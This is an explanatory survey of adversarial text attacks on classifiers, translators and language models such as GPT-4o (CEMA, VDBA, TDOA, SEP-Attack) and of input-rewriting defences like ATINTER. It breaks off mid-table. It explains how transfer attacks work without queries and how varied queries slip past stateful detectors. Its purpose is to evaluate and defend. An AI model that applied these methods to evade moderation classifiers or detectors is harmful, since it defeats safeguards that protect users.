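# Defending text classifiers and translators against adversarial text: input rewriting, prepended prompts and adversarial training

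## Adversarial texts and how attacks and defences are scored

An adversarial text, or adversarial example, is a text that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or different output. The change is meant to preserve the text's meaning. The usual targets are text classifiers, which assign labels such as "negative" or "spam", and machine translators. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, trace the subject to work on images by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and date the first attack on text to 2016. Since then, researchers have built attacks, which search for such texts, and defences, which try to keep the output of the attacked model (the target model) correct despite them. Researchers working on attacks and defences use the same few scores, but don't always define them the same way.

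### Typos and synonyms

The smallest attacks change single characters. Huq and Pervin describe an attack by Hosseini on Perspective, a tool from Google and Jigsaw that rates how toxic a comment is. Adding a dot or a space inside an abusive word, or swapping two of its letters, was enough to lower the rating. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, changed the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) to "Puorquoi faire cela ?", which a French reader can still easily understand. A translation model that uses a fixed list of words has no entry for "Puorquoi", and the researchers chose their letter swaps to produce such unknown words.

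Other attacks replace whole words, usually with synonyms. Huq and Pervin reprint an example from Alzantot and colleagues (2018), in which a classifier labelled a film review negative with 78.0% confidence. The review complained of terrible acting and a terrible plot. After a few changes, such as replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", the classifier labelled it positive with 59.8% confidence. Attacks on translators sometimes use replacements that are not synonyms. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in an English sentence that named Oregon as the most eager participant in a driving experiment. Only the name should have changed in the French translation, but the translation system under attack also dropped the part about being the most eager. Other attacks alter whole sentences. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla,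 includes paraphrases and texts translated into another language and back.

### The formal definition

Write f for the target model, x for the original text and x′ for the changed one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, whose attack goes by the name CEMA, set two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

One definition requires an adversarial text to change the model's output while its similarity to the original text stays at or above a threshold ε, set at 0.8. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compares eleven defences, instead requires the output f(x′) to differ from the true label y, and sets the threshold at 0.84.

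The similarity is nearly always cosine similarity. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. With invented vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (5, 0) it is 15/25 = 0.6, which would fail either threshold. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, and different encoders give different scores to the same pair of texts, so a threshold of 0.8 in one paper is not necessarily laxer than 0.84 in another. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called TDOA, which shares its first author with CEMA and uses the threshold as a stopping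 point. It stops editing a text once the similarity falls to 0.94, so a finished example may score slightly below that. Passing a similarity test does not establish that a text has kept its meaning.

For translation, Michel and colleagues say that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source language and destroy it in the output. They point out that without the first condition, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial". The translation would change a great deal, but correctly, because the meaning of the source had changed.

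### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, an attacker has full access to the target model and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's error. All other settings are black-box.

Query-based attacks refine each example by repeatedly querying the target model. An attacker who sees only the output probabilities (soft labels) can find the words worth replacing by deleting each word and measuring how far the probability of the current label falls. An attacker who sees only the final label (the hard label) can't measure this effect until the label changes, and so needs more attempts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that such attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical.

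An attacker may also know nothing about the target model. A transfer-based attack prepares its examples on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then submits them to the target model in the hope that they work there too. In practice, the attacker often does get some information from the target. CEMA sends it 100 queries in total before the attack itself. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes no queries while preparing its examples, but then submits up to ten candidates for each text and counts a success if any of them works.

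That last rule affects the scores. In the TDOA tests on GPT-4o, which used short messages labelled by emotion, Wang and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded on 40.8% of texts with one candidate per text and 63.7% with five.

### Scores for classifiers

Clean accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly before any attack. Accuracy after attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change every text. Attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct texts that the attack turns wrong. *SemRoDe* (2024) defines accuracy after attack as the number of failed attacks divided by the number of texts, and attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of texts that were not skipped. Skipped texts are those the classifier got wrong before the attack.

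Suppose two defences each face the same 100 texts. The figures are invented.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack (clean accuracy) | 96 (96%) | 80 (80%) |
| Of those, turned wrong by the attack | 48 | 36 |
| Attack success rate | 48/96 = 50% | 36/80 = 45% |
| Accuracy after attack | 48/100 = 48% | 44/100 = 44% |

B has the lower attack success rate, but A has the higher accuracy after attack. Accuracy after attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, so a defence that makes the classifier worse on ordinary texts can achieve a lower attack success rate and still produce fewer correct labels.

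Published results contain small reversals of this kind. Li and colleagues tested defences for BERT, a widely used language model, on news articles against TextFooler, a synonym attack. With training on adversarial examples, accuracy after attack was 38.6% and the attack's success rate was 58.9%. RanMASK, which averages predictions over randomly masked copies of the text, was slightly worse on accuracy after attack, at 37.9%, but slightly better on success rate, at 58.7%. The clean accuracies were 94.4% and 91.7%, respectively. The attack scores rest on 1,000 texts, with a sampling error of about one and a half percentage points, so neither gap in those scores shows which defence is better.

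*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so that clean accuracy doesn't confound the result. This is reasonable, because those texts provide no information about the attack. But the success rate alone then doesn't show how a defence affects ordinary texts, so a reader also needs clean accuracy.

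Other papers define these terms differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines attack success rate as clean accuracy minus accuracy after attack. This would give 48 points for A and 36 for B. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), which tests a rewriting defence, defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate. If that success rate covers only initially correct texts, B has an adversarial accuracy of 55%, even though it labels only 44 of the 100 texts correctly after the attack.

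Definitions of a successful attack also differ. The conditions given above for CEMA, and the equivalent one for TDOA, require only that the predicted label change. An appendix to the CEMA paper adds that the original label must have been correct. Take defence B again and suppose that the attack also changes the label on 12 of the 20 texts that B had wrong. Counting every change gives a success rate of 48%, against 45% under the stricter rule. Some of those 12 changes may have corrected a mistake. The choice of rule hardly matters for a classifier that is nearly always right, but large language models used as classifiers are often less accurate. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B labelled 75.0% of news articles correctly, so the stricter rule would exclude a quarter of the texts.

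Language models complicate scoring because they can answer with a label that was not on the list. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Happy" when the options include "Joy" but not "Happy". Taken literally, their condition would count a change from "Joy" to "Happy" as a successful attack.

For classifiers that can give a text several labels, the TDOA paper introduces the label intersection attack success rate, which is the share of the original labels that disappear after the attack, averaged over all texts. If a text had the labels joy, surprise and love, and the attacked version gets joy and anger, two of the three original labels are gone and the text scores 67%. The new label, anger, does not affect the score.

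All these figures also depend on the limits placed on the attacker. Li and colleagues let an attack change at most 30% of the words in a news article and capped the queries for each text at 50 times the number of words in it. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no limit on queries and notes that the field has no established protocol.

### Scores for translators

A translation has no single label that an attack could change, so researchers score it against a human reference translation. The most common measure is BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference.

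In an invented example, the reference is "the nurse gave him the wrong tablets today", and the system writes "pills" instead of "tablets". The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. Their product is 0.25, and the fourth root of that is 0.71. One synonym has lowered a good translation's score by almost 0.3 from the maximum of 1, because BLEU needs exact matches between words, a weakness that Michel and colleagues note.

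Now suppose a typo in the source leads the system to write "the nurse gave him the tablets". The shares are 6/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, which combine to 0.80. The output has six words and the reference has eight, so this is multiplied by a penalty of 0.72, giving a BLEU of 0.57. The relative decrease in BLEU is the fall divided by the starting score, here (0.71 − 0.57)/0.71, or about a fifth. Michel and colleagues recommend the relative figure because some language pairs are easier than others, and a fall of 0.10 halves a score of 0.20 but takes only a sixth off a score of 0.60.

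Sadrizadeh and colleagues turn this into a success rate by counting an attack as successful when BLEU drops below half its original value. The nurse example would not count as a success, even though the translation omits "wrong" and so loses the sentence's main point.

Many papers also report chrF, which compares runs of characters and so gives partial credit when only the ending of a word differs. Michel and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements significantly better than BLEU did. They also suggest adding the similarity between the original and altered source texts to the relative decrease in the translation's score. A sum above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source. On one French–English system, their typos scored 0.87 + 0.24 = 1.11. Replacing words with others close to them in the model's vocabulary space scored 0.78 + 0.15 = 0.93, so by this measure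 that attack damaged the source more than the translation.

The main results for CEMA give plain BLEU after the attack but no score for the unattacked sentences, so a low value such as 0.14 does not show how much the attack lowered the score.

### The recurring datasets

SST5 contains sentences from film reviews, with five labels from very negative to very positive. Emotion contains Twitter messages, each with one of six labels: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear or surprise. AG News contains short news articles sorted by topic, averaging 44 words. IMDB contains whole film reviews, labelled positive or negative, averaging 208 words. Opus100 contains sentences paired with their translations. The attacks on translators use its English–French and English–Chinese pairs.

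Longer texts can be easier to attack. In tests by Li and colleagues, undefended BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1% on AG News and 10.3% on the longer IMDB reviews, although the attacker could change a smaller share of the words in the reviews. They attribute the difference to the larger number of possible changes in a long text.

### Where a defence can act

One defence, the preceding modifier, is a language model that corrects or rewrites every input before the target model receives it. It needs no access to the target model. Wang and colleagues chose one when they tested defences against CEMA because they could not retrain the commercial translators of Baidu and Alibaba.

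A defence can also leave the text unchanged and add to the model's input. With a warning prompt, the defender tells a language model, before or after the input, that the text may be adversarial. This requires a model that follows instructions, and in the TDOA tests Wang and colleagues report results for it only on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, not on the smaller classifiers. A trained prefix replaces the written warning with vectors trained for robustness while the model stays fixed.

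The remaining place to defend a model is its weights, which adversarial training changes by training the model on adversarial examples that carry the correct label or translation. Huq and Pervin (2020) put altered inputs and altered training in the same class of defence, but the two require very different access. Anyone who can pass text to a model can rewrite that text first, whereas adversarial training requires being able to change the weights.

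## How attacks carry over from one model to another

A transfer-based attack succeeds when two models make the same mistake. Models trained on similar texts pick up many of the same accidental associations between words and labels, so a synonym that misleads one may well mislead another. The attacker searches for such synonyms on the substitute model, where they can run any number of queries and see all the probabilities, so capping queries or hiding probabilities on the target doesn't interfere with the search.

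### The early study of transfer

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of transfer between text classifiers. Most of the models it tested have fallen out of use, but it still gives the clearest evidence of why transfer happens. The researchers compared 63 classifiers. Most were older neural networks, either convolutional networks, which pick out short patterns of words, or LSTMs, which read a text in order. A few belonged to the BERT family. The researchers trained all of them on the same data, either film reviews or AG News. They then attacked 1,000 texts on one model and tested 500 of the examples that fooled it on the other models.

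On AG News, with a synonym attack called PWWS, 44.8% of the examples made on LSTMs fooled other LSTMs, but only 19.0% fooled BERT-family models. Transfer was easier in the opposite direction, with 35.7% of the examples made on BERT-family models fooling LSTMs.

Yuan and colleagues tested which differences between models reduce transfer. Their baseline was transfer between two copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. Changing the tokenisation, meaning whether a model reads whole words, pieces of words or single characters, lowered transfer by 28.6 percentage points. Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, and changing the number of layers by 6.6. A second attack, based on a genetic algorithm, gave the same order but far smaller effects, with tokenisation lowering transfer by 3.0 points.

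The researchers also used an ensemble of six models to build a list of word replacements, ranked by how far each one lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label across the training texts. An attacker can apply the list without querying the target model. This attack succeeded on 69.0% of AG News texts, averaged over the 63 models, almost exactly as often as PWWS, which needed about 176 queries per text. It succeeded on 33.0% against BERT alone.

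They then made a similar list without a model, by counting how often each word occurred with each label in the training data. In the film reviews, "toilet" was associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones. Attacks using this list still succeeded on 39.6% of the news articles and 79.0% of the film reviews. Much of the transfer between these classifiers therefore came from the data they shared. Attackers outside the laboratory rarely have the target's training data, so these rates probably overstate how well the method would work for them.

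Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *CT-GAT*, tried to attack classifiers without a substitute model for the target's task. They trained a text generator on adversarial examples that had already fooled hate-speech and sentiment classifiers, then used it to attack BERT on ten datasets covering five tasks. The success rate was 99.2% on one disinformation dataset but 4.2% on a spam-detection dataset of emails. The attack needs some feedback from the target, because it submits one candidate after another to see which works, and it averaged about six queries on the disinformation dataset.

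Lv and colleagues had five people check 40 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. The evaluators judged that 83.5% of the altered hate-speech texts still conveyed malicious intent. The rest no longer had the property the classifier was supposed to detect, so a changed label on those texts was not a mistake.

### What four recent attacks need

Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 require less of the attacker. Three of them, CEMA, VDBA and TDOA, have the same first author and assume that the substitute model only needs to sort texts into a few broad groups, rather than imitate the target.

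In CEMA, the attacker sends 100 unlabelled texts to the target and records all its outputs, such as a label and a translation. A clustering algorithm then divides the texts, each encoded together with its outputs, into two groups. The attacker trains a substitute classifier to predict a text's group, runs several existing attacks against it, and keeps, for each text, the version that fools the most similarly trained substitutes. Because the groups reflect all the target's outputs, the attacker hopes that one altered text will spoil both the classification and the translation.

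VDBA, described by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, does not query the target at all. The attacker has only the texts to alter, about 2,000 in the main tests, and groups them by content. Texts near the border between two groups are hard to attack this way, because a tiny change can move them into the other group without affecting the target. VDBA therefore divides each group again, trains further substitutes on the smaller groups and chooses among the candidates from all the substitutes. With only five texts, it still succeeded on about 27% of Emotion messages and 37–45% of SST5 sentences.

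TDOA falls between these two. The attacker gets the target model's labels for 50 texts, sorts the texts into three groups and trains a substitute model. CEMA accepts any change of group, whereas TDOA pushes each text towards the group farthest from it in meaning. The published query counts are one or five per text, depending on how many candidates the attacker submits, and exclude the queries used to label the 50 texts beforehand.

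SEP-Attack uses substitute models that perform the same task as the target. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues combined two of its relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, with an LSTM and a convolutional network. They gave the four models several different sets of weights so that the candidate texts would not all exploit the same weakness. Each candidate starts with more replaced words than the limit allows, and the method then restores the original words that contribute least. The attacker needs trained models for the same task, which are easy to find for film reviews but much harder for a company's private categories.

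The weighting seems to matter little. With random weights, SEP-Attack's success rate on AG News fell from 58.8% to 57.3%, a difference within the sampling error for 500 texts. On the same texts, an earlier ensemble attack reached 12.7% and the word-replacement list of Yuan and colleagues reached 22.4%, so most of the improvement must come from how SEP-Attack chooses its replacements.

Query limits still help defenders somewhat. CEMA's success rates on fine-tuned classifiers ranged from 32.1% to 59.3% with ten queries in total instead of 100, and from 67.5% to 91.7% with 2,000. But any usable service has to allow at least ten queries, and VDBA needs none. A detector that looks for long runs of nearly identical queries would also find little, because CEMA's 100 texts are all different and look like ordinary use.

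### Results without a defence

The table gives attack success rates and, for CEMA's attacks on translators, the BLEU score after the attack, where a lower score means more damage. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. Opus-MT and T5-small are freely available translation models. MR is a set of short film reviews and Yelp is a set of business reviews, with each review labelled positive or negative.

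| Attack | Contact with the target beforehand | Tries per text | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEMA | 100 queries | 1 | Four DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers | 59.6–80.8% |
| CEMA | 100 queries | 1 | Opus-MT, English–Chinese | BLEU 0.14 (SST5), 0.15 (Emotion) |
| CEMA | 100 queries | 1 | T5-small, English–French | BLEU 0.18 (SST5), 0.23 (Emotion) |
| CEMA | 100 queries | 1 | Baidu, English–French | BLEU 0.29 (SST5), 0.35 (Emotion) |
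| CEMA | 100 queries | 1 | Alibaba, English–Chinese | BLEU 0.15 (SST5), 0.29 (Emotion) |
| VDBA | None | 1 | DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers | 42.1–52.1% |
| TDOA | 50 queries | 1 | GPT-4o | 32.0% (SST5), 40.8% (Emotion) |
| TDOA | 50 queries | 1 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% (SST5), 50.3% (Emotion) |
| SEP-Attack | None | 10 | BERT | 58.8% (AG News), 70.2% (MR), 93.0% (Yelp), 99.1% (IMDB) |

CEMA's highest figure, 80.8%, comes from a film-review classifier tested on Twitter messages, although the paper's main results table lists it under the Emotion classifier. On the kind of text the classifiers were built for, the figures ranged from 59.6% to 75.7%.

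The BLEU scores are harder to interpret. SST5 and Emotion contain no reference translations, so Wang and colleagues probably compared each output with the system's own translation of the unaltered sentence. If so, the scores fell partly because the systems correctly translated words that the attack had changed. The TDOA tests used Opus100, which does have references. One try lowered Google Translate's BLEU by 23% for French and 41% for Chinese, and Baidu's and Alibaba's by 40–57%. But the altered sentences had a similarity of only about 0.87 to the originals, compared with about 0.97 in the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so these drops may also partly reflect changes to the source sentences.

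CEMA and VDBA succeeded less often against large language models than against the small classifiers. CEMA changed the label on 32.1–38.6% of texts for GPT-4o and on about 37% for Claude 3.5. VDBA's rates on GPT-4o were 27.7% and 35.4%. In a control test for CEMA, deleting the last letter from 40% of the words, chosen at random, changed GPT-4o's label on about 15% of texts. A sizeable share of CEMA's successes on GPT-4o may therefore have nothing to do with its substitutes. Wang and colleagues report no such control for TDOA, nor how often GPT-4o changes its label when given the same text twice.

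GPT-4.1 is the newest model in these four sets of tests. More capable models have since superseded it and all the other language models named here, and these results are a poor guide to how newer models would fare. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models pretrained on more data were harder to fool with attacks transferred from other models, but TDOA succeeded more often on GPT-4.1 than on the older GPT-4o.

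### Why the rates are not comparable

These percentages don't rank the attacks fairly, because SEP-Attack gets ten tries per text and the others in the table get one. No simple correction removes that advantage. TDOA's first try on GPT-4o succeeded on 40.8% of Emotion texts. If its five tries were independent and equally good, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.592⁵, or 93%, of texts, but Wang and colleagues found 63.7%. Candidates for the same text evidently tend to fail together, so calculating a one-try rate from a ten-try rate requires the individual results.

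The labels differ too. On SST5, a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success, while on Yelp the attack has to reverse the predicted sentiment. In the CEMA tests, the model listed as the RoBERTa emotion classifier was trained on GoEmotions, which has 28 labels, many of them similar in meaning. The length of the IMDB reviews also helps SEP-Attack.

The attacks also have different definitions of success. Liu and colleagues count only texts that the target first classified correctly. In the VDBA paper, Wang and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples. This calculation might leave out texts for which VDBA found no candidate that met its own thresholds, which would raise the success rate.

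The test set-up can greatly affect an attack's success rate. TextBugger, an older attack that mixes typos with word replacements, succeeded against a DistilBERT classifier on 30.4% of SST5 texts in the VDBA tests, using about 31 queries per text. In the TDOA tests, with the same dataset and type of classifier, it succeeded on 79.1%, using about 40. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between the four newer attacks.

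Some successes are also doubtful as adversarial examples. In one IMDB review shown by Liu and colleagues, SEP-Attack changed "good performances" to "adequate performances" and "challenged" to "disproved". In a news article, it changed an employers' "organisation" to "organisms". A classifier that rates a review less positively because it calls the performances adequate has not clearly made an error, and the 99.1% on IMDB includes such examples.

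### Do coarse labels explain the transfer?

Wang and colleagues explain the success of CEMA, VDBA and TDOA with one hypothesis, which they illustrate with animals. Suppose the target distinguishes breeds of dog and the substitute only separates dogs from everything else. If an altered picture of a corgi no longer counts as a dog, it should no longer count as a corgi either. In the same way, a text pushed out of the coarse group "positive" should lose the finer label "joy" or "love". With s for the substitute and f for the target, the hypothesis is that

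if s(x′) ≠ s(x), then, as a tendency, f(x′) ≠ f(x).

This would follow logically within a single consistent classifier, because every corgi is a dog, but it doesn't follow between two models. An adversarial text is supposed to keep its meaning, so an accurate target should keep both the coarse label and the fine one. The attack carries over only if the target repeats the substitute's mistake, and the nesting of one set of labels inside the other doesn't explain why it would. The clusters may not even fit inside the target's categories. The VDBA paper notes that neutral texts often end up in a positive or a negative group.

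The best evidence that the substitute's groups matter comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues applied VDBA to SST5 sentences and varied the target's training data. The attack succeeded on 45.0% of texts against a RoBERTa model trained on SST5's five sentiment labels, but on 19.4% against one trained to sort questions into six types. The number of labels is nearly the same, so the drop fits the view that the substitute's groups must be related to the target's labels. However, the drop might also occur because a question classifier puts most film reviews into a single category and rarely changes its answer, whatever the attack.

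The same test gave 85.7% against a model with 28 emotion labels and 33.8% against one with three sentiment labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that finer labels are closer together, so it is easier to push a text from one label to another. That is plausible, but random edits would also change finer labels more easily, and they did not test random edits here.

TDOA provides further support. When Wang and colleagues replaced its clustered substitute with models resembling the target, success fell by about 23 points for language models and 26 for multi-label classifiers. This is surprising because Yuan and colleagues found that attacks transfer best between similar models. For the language models, the replacement was Claude. TDOA chooses words based on changes in the substitute's probabilities, and the paper does not explain how the researchers obtained these from Claude, so the 23-point drop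 may partly reflect a worse search.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. If coarser labels transfer better, fewer clusters should always help. Two clusters worked best in the CEMA and VDBA tests, but with TDOA, success on language models rose from 38.0% with two clusters to 50.4% with four, while similarity to the original text fell from 0.976 to 0.947. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that TDOA targets the farthest cluster, which is farther away when there are more clusters. Larger edits could also explain it.

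The attacks also seem to work without clusters that capture much meaning. For VDBA, replacing a pretrained encoder with one-hot vectors, which record words but not their meanings, lowered attack success by only about 1.5 points. In the CEMA tests, no encoding was consistently better than the others. Clusters based on shared vocabulary can still follow sentiment to some degree, but if success depended on finding the right broad categories, one would expect the encoding to matter more.

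Much of the attacks' success comes from having several candidates to choose from. CEMA's success rates fell to 24.7–50.4% when the attacker made one candidate per text instead of three. VDBA's success rates were 28.6–40.9% with a single level of coarse groups and 42.1–52.1% with further levels, but those levels add both finer groups and more candidates, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

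Two simple experiments would test the hypothesis more directly. The first would compare edits of the same size, checking whether the target's label changes more often when the edit flips the substitute's coarse label than when it doesn't. The second would train the substitute on randomly assigned groups. If attacks transferred nearly as well with random groups, the coarse labels would not be the reason for the transfer. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment for any of the three attacks.

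## Rewriting the text before the model reads it

A rewriting defence leaves the target model alone and changes the text that reaches it. With f for the target model and M for the rewriter, the output for a text x is no longer f(x) but

f(M(x)).

M has to process every text, because the defender doesn't know which ones an attacker has altered. If x′ is an altered version of x, f should give the same output for the rewritten x′ as for the original, so that f(M(x′)) = f(x). Rewriting an ordinary text x shouldn't change the output either, so f(M(x)) = f(x). M would meet both conditions if it turned every x′ back into x and left every x unchanged.

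### Why no rewriter can do this perfectly

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* gives an example in which TextFooler changes "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". The rewriter M should restore "child" and "beach" if the new sentence came from TextFooler, but leave it alone if somebody wrote it with no attack in mind. M can't do both, because it receives the same words either way.

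In practice, M only has to produce a sentence that means the same as the original and that f labels correctly. Heavy rewriting has a fair chance of doing this. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so their examples tend to lie just past the boundary between two labels, where almost any further rewording can restore the correct label. But the same rewording can give an ordinary borderline text the wrong label, or drop a word the label depends on, such as "not" or "barely". A rewriter that changes more will usually undo more attacks but also damage more ordinary texts.

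M has less freedom to change text meant for a translator than text meant for a classifier. A summary of a news article usually keeps the article's topic, so a topic classifier can work from it, but a translation of the summary would omit part of the source. Even a faithful paraphrase changes tone and word choice, which a good translation should preserve.

### A misspelling and a synonym

The simplest rewriter is a grammar corrector. In another example from *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, the attack TextBugger puts a space inside "awful", producing "I love these aw ful 80's summer camp movies". The target model would process two fragments instead of one word. Since "awful" is the only likely correction, a grammar corrector would restore the original sentence, so M(x′) = x. The target model would then give the same label as it would have without the attack.

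Suppose the corrector receives "The youngster is at the shore". The spelling and grammar are fine, so a corrector that works properly returns the sentence unchanged. Then M(x′) = x′, and the attack works as well as it would without a defence. If the defender also asks for clearer wording, the corrector might replace "youngster" with "child", but nothing in the sentence shows which word the author originally used.

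Some attacks make the original text even harder to recover. In the same paper's example, BAE, which uses a language model to find words that fit the context, changes "The government made a quick decision" to "The doctor made a quick decision". The new sentence is fluent and correct but has lost the original meaning, so neither a corrector nor a paraphraser could recover "government" from it. The change in meaning also makes it an unfair adversarial example.

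### Correcting errors

Wang and colleagues used CoEdIT-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model for correcting text, to defend classifiers and translators against CEMA. They instructed it to fix grammar and spelling and to make the text clearer, more concise and more readable. The method works on any text, and neither the corrector nor the target model needs further training. Wang and colleagues say this is the approach of an earlier paper with the same first author, but the two methods differ in an important way.

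The earlier work, *Punctuation-level Attack* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023), studied attacks that insert, move, delete or replace a single punctuation mark. In one example, the classifier judged a sentence ending in "Klaus guilty of murder" to be acceptable English with 99.7% confidence. When the researchers added a comma after "guilty", it judged the sentence unacceptable with 96.6% confidence.

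As a defence, they trained CoEdIT-XXL to restore the original sentences from attacked versions. They tested it on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, with two classifiers and two of the attacks, inserting a mark and moving one. With one attempt per sentence, the defence lowered the attacks' success rate from 28.8–67.4% to 20.7–23.4%. With five attempts, it lowered the rate from 63.6–76.0% to 30.0–39.6%.

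We can infer little from these results about the untrained corrector in the CEMA tests. A model trained on pairs of altered and original text learns to reverse one kind of change and leave other errors in place, because the originals contain those errors too. A model given a general instruction to fix grammar should fix every error it finds. That would be a poor defence on CoLA, where the classifier is meant to detect those errors. Once the corrector has repaired an unacceptable sentence, the correct label for the new sentence is "acceptable", which is wrong for the original.

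Even the trained modifier may have changed the label on some sentences itself. The one-attempt success rates after the defence are nearly identical, although they started almost 40 points apart. We would expect this if the modifier changed the label on a roughly fixed share of sentences, whatever the attack. Running it on unattacked sentences would have settled the question, but the researchers report no such test.

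Formento, Foo and colleagues found in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based NLP Systems* that ordinary grammar checking did not mitigate attacks that insert punctuation, mainly apostrophes and hyphens. They tested three tasks and six models. A corrector therefore seems to need training on such attacks to correct them.

Wang and colleagues report results for the untrained corrector only against CEMA, which it weakened but did not stop. Its performance against TextFooler or TextBugger alone is unknown, though the two example sentences above suggest it would handle typos much better than synonyms.

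### Training a rewriter on an attack

A rewriter can learn to reverse synonym swaps with enough training examples. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) introduced a rewriter called ATINTER, built on T5, a language model that turns one text into another. The standard version has 220 million parameters, one-fiftieth as many as CoEdIT-XXL.

To make the training data, the researchers ran TextFooler on every text in the classifier's training set. TextFooler changes one word at a time, and each change lowers the probability of the correct label until the label flips. An attack with k changes therefore produces k altered versions of the text, the last of which fools the classifier. The researchers paired all k versions with the original, since every step had moved the text in the wrong direction. They also paired each original with itself, to teach ATINTER to leave clean text alone. In symbols,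 with x′ᵢ for the text after i changes, they trained the rewriter towards

M(x′ᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k, and M(x) = x.

A rewriter can learn from such pairs which words TextFooler tends to replace and with what, which a grammar corrector does not learn. The drawback is that ATINTER may also replace a word the author chose, as if TextFooler had inserted it.

The main test used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with BERT as the target model. Each attack query passed through ATINTER before reaching BERT. Against TextFooler, adversarial accuracy (100 minus the attack success rate) rose from 4.8% to 24.0%, and the average number of queries the attack needed per text rose from 95 to 137. Mean adversarial accuracy over five attacks rose from 20.4% to 29.4%. ATINTER also helped against DeepWordBug, which changes characters and was not used in training, raising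 adversarial accuracy from 18.6% to 25.3%. Against BAE it made almost no difference, 34.2% compared with 33.9%. The researchers suggest this is because BAE finds replacement words differently from TextFooler. Another likely reason is that many of BAE's replacements, like "doctor" for "government", give no indication of the original word.

On SST-2, the attacks still succeeded about 70% of the time on average, but larger rewriters worked much better. Across the same five attacks, accuracy under attack was 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5, barely better than with no defence. It rose to 37.8% with a 770-million-parameter T5 and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% with all three. This is the best reason to think that results from 2023 understate what rewriting can do, since current language models are far more capable than any of these.

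A defender can also put ATINTER in front of a model it wasn't trained for. The rewriter trained on SST-2 with BERT raised RoBERTa's adversarial accuracy against TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%, a slightly larger gain than for BERT. This fits the evidence that similar models share weaknesses, since the attack picks similar words for both and the same repairs undo them.

Moving a rewriter to a different task worked less well. In front of a BERT classifier for AG News, the rewriter trained on SST-2 film reviews raised adversarial accuracy from 18.2% to 30.8%, while one trained on AG News itself reached 73.0%. On MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the SST-2 rewriter raised accuracy only from 1.1% to 2.8%. The exception was MR, the other set of film reviews, where the SST-2 rewriter reached 29.3% and one trained on MR reached 21.1%. MR has about 10,000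 training texts to SST-2's 67,000, so the amount of training data seems to have mattered more than training on the same dataset.

The researchers also tried to train the rewriter without using an attack. They replaced a random 15% of the words in 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with related words, then trained the rewriter to restore the originals. This alone gave 9.6% against TextFooler on SST-2. Doing it before the usual training raised the result from 24.0% to 26.5%. Random replacements are evidently a poor substitute for an attack, which picks the words that do the most damage.

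### Rephrasing the whole text

A more capable language model can reword a text thoroughly without having seen the attack. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to produce three versions of every input: a summary, a translation into another language and back into English, and a paraphrase in a neutral tone without distinctive style or complicated syntax. The target model labels all three, and the majority label is used. If all three labels differ, the summary's label is used, because summaries did best overall.

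The table gives accuracy on SST-2 with BERT as the target model. In the last column, three copies of GPT-2 do the rewriting. Jiang and colleagues trained them to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 sentences from the internet. GPT-2 is much smaller than GPT-4o and can run on the defender's own computers.

| Attack | No defence | ATINTER | GPT-4o, three versions | GPT-2, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
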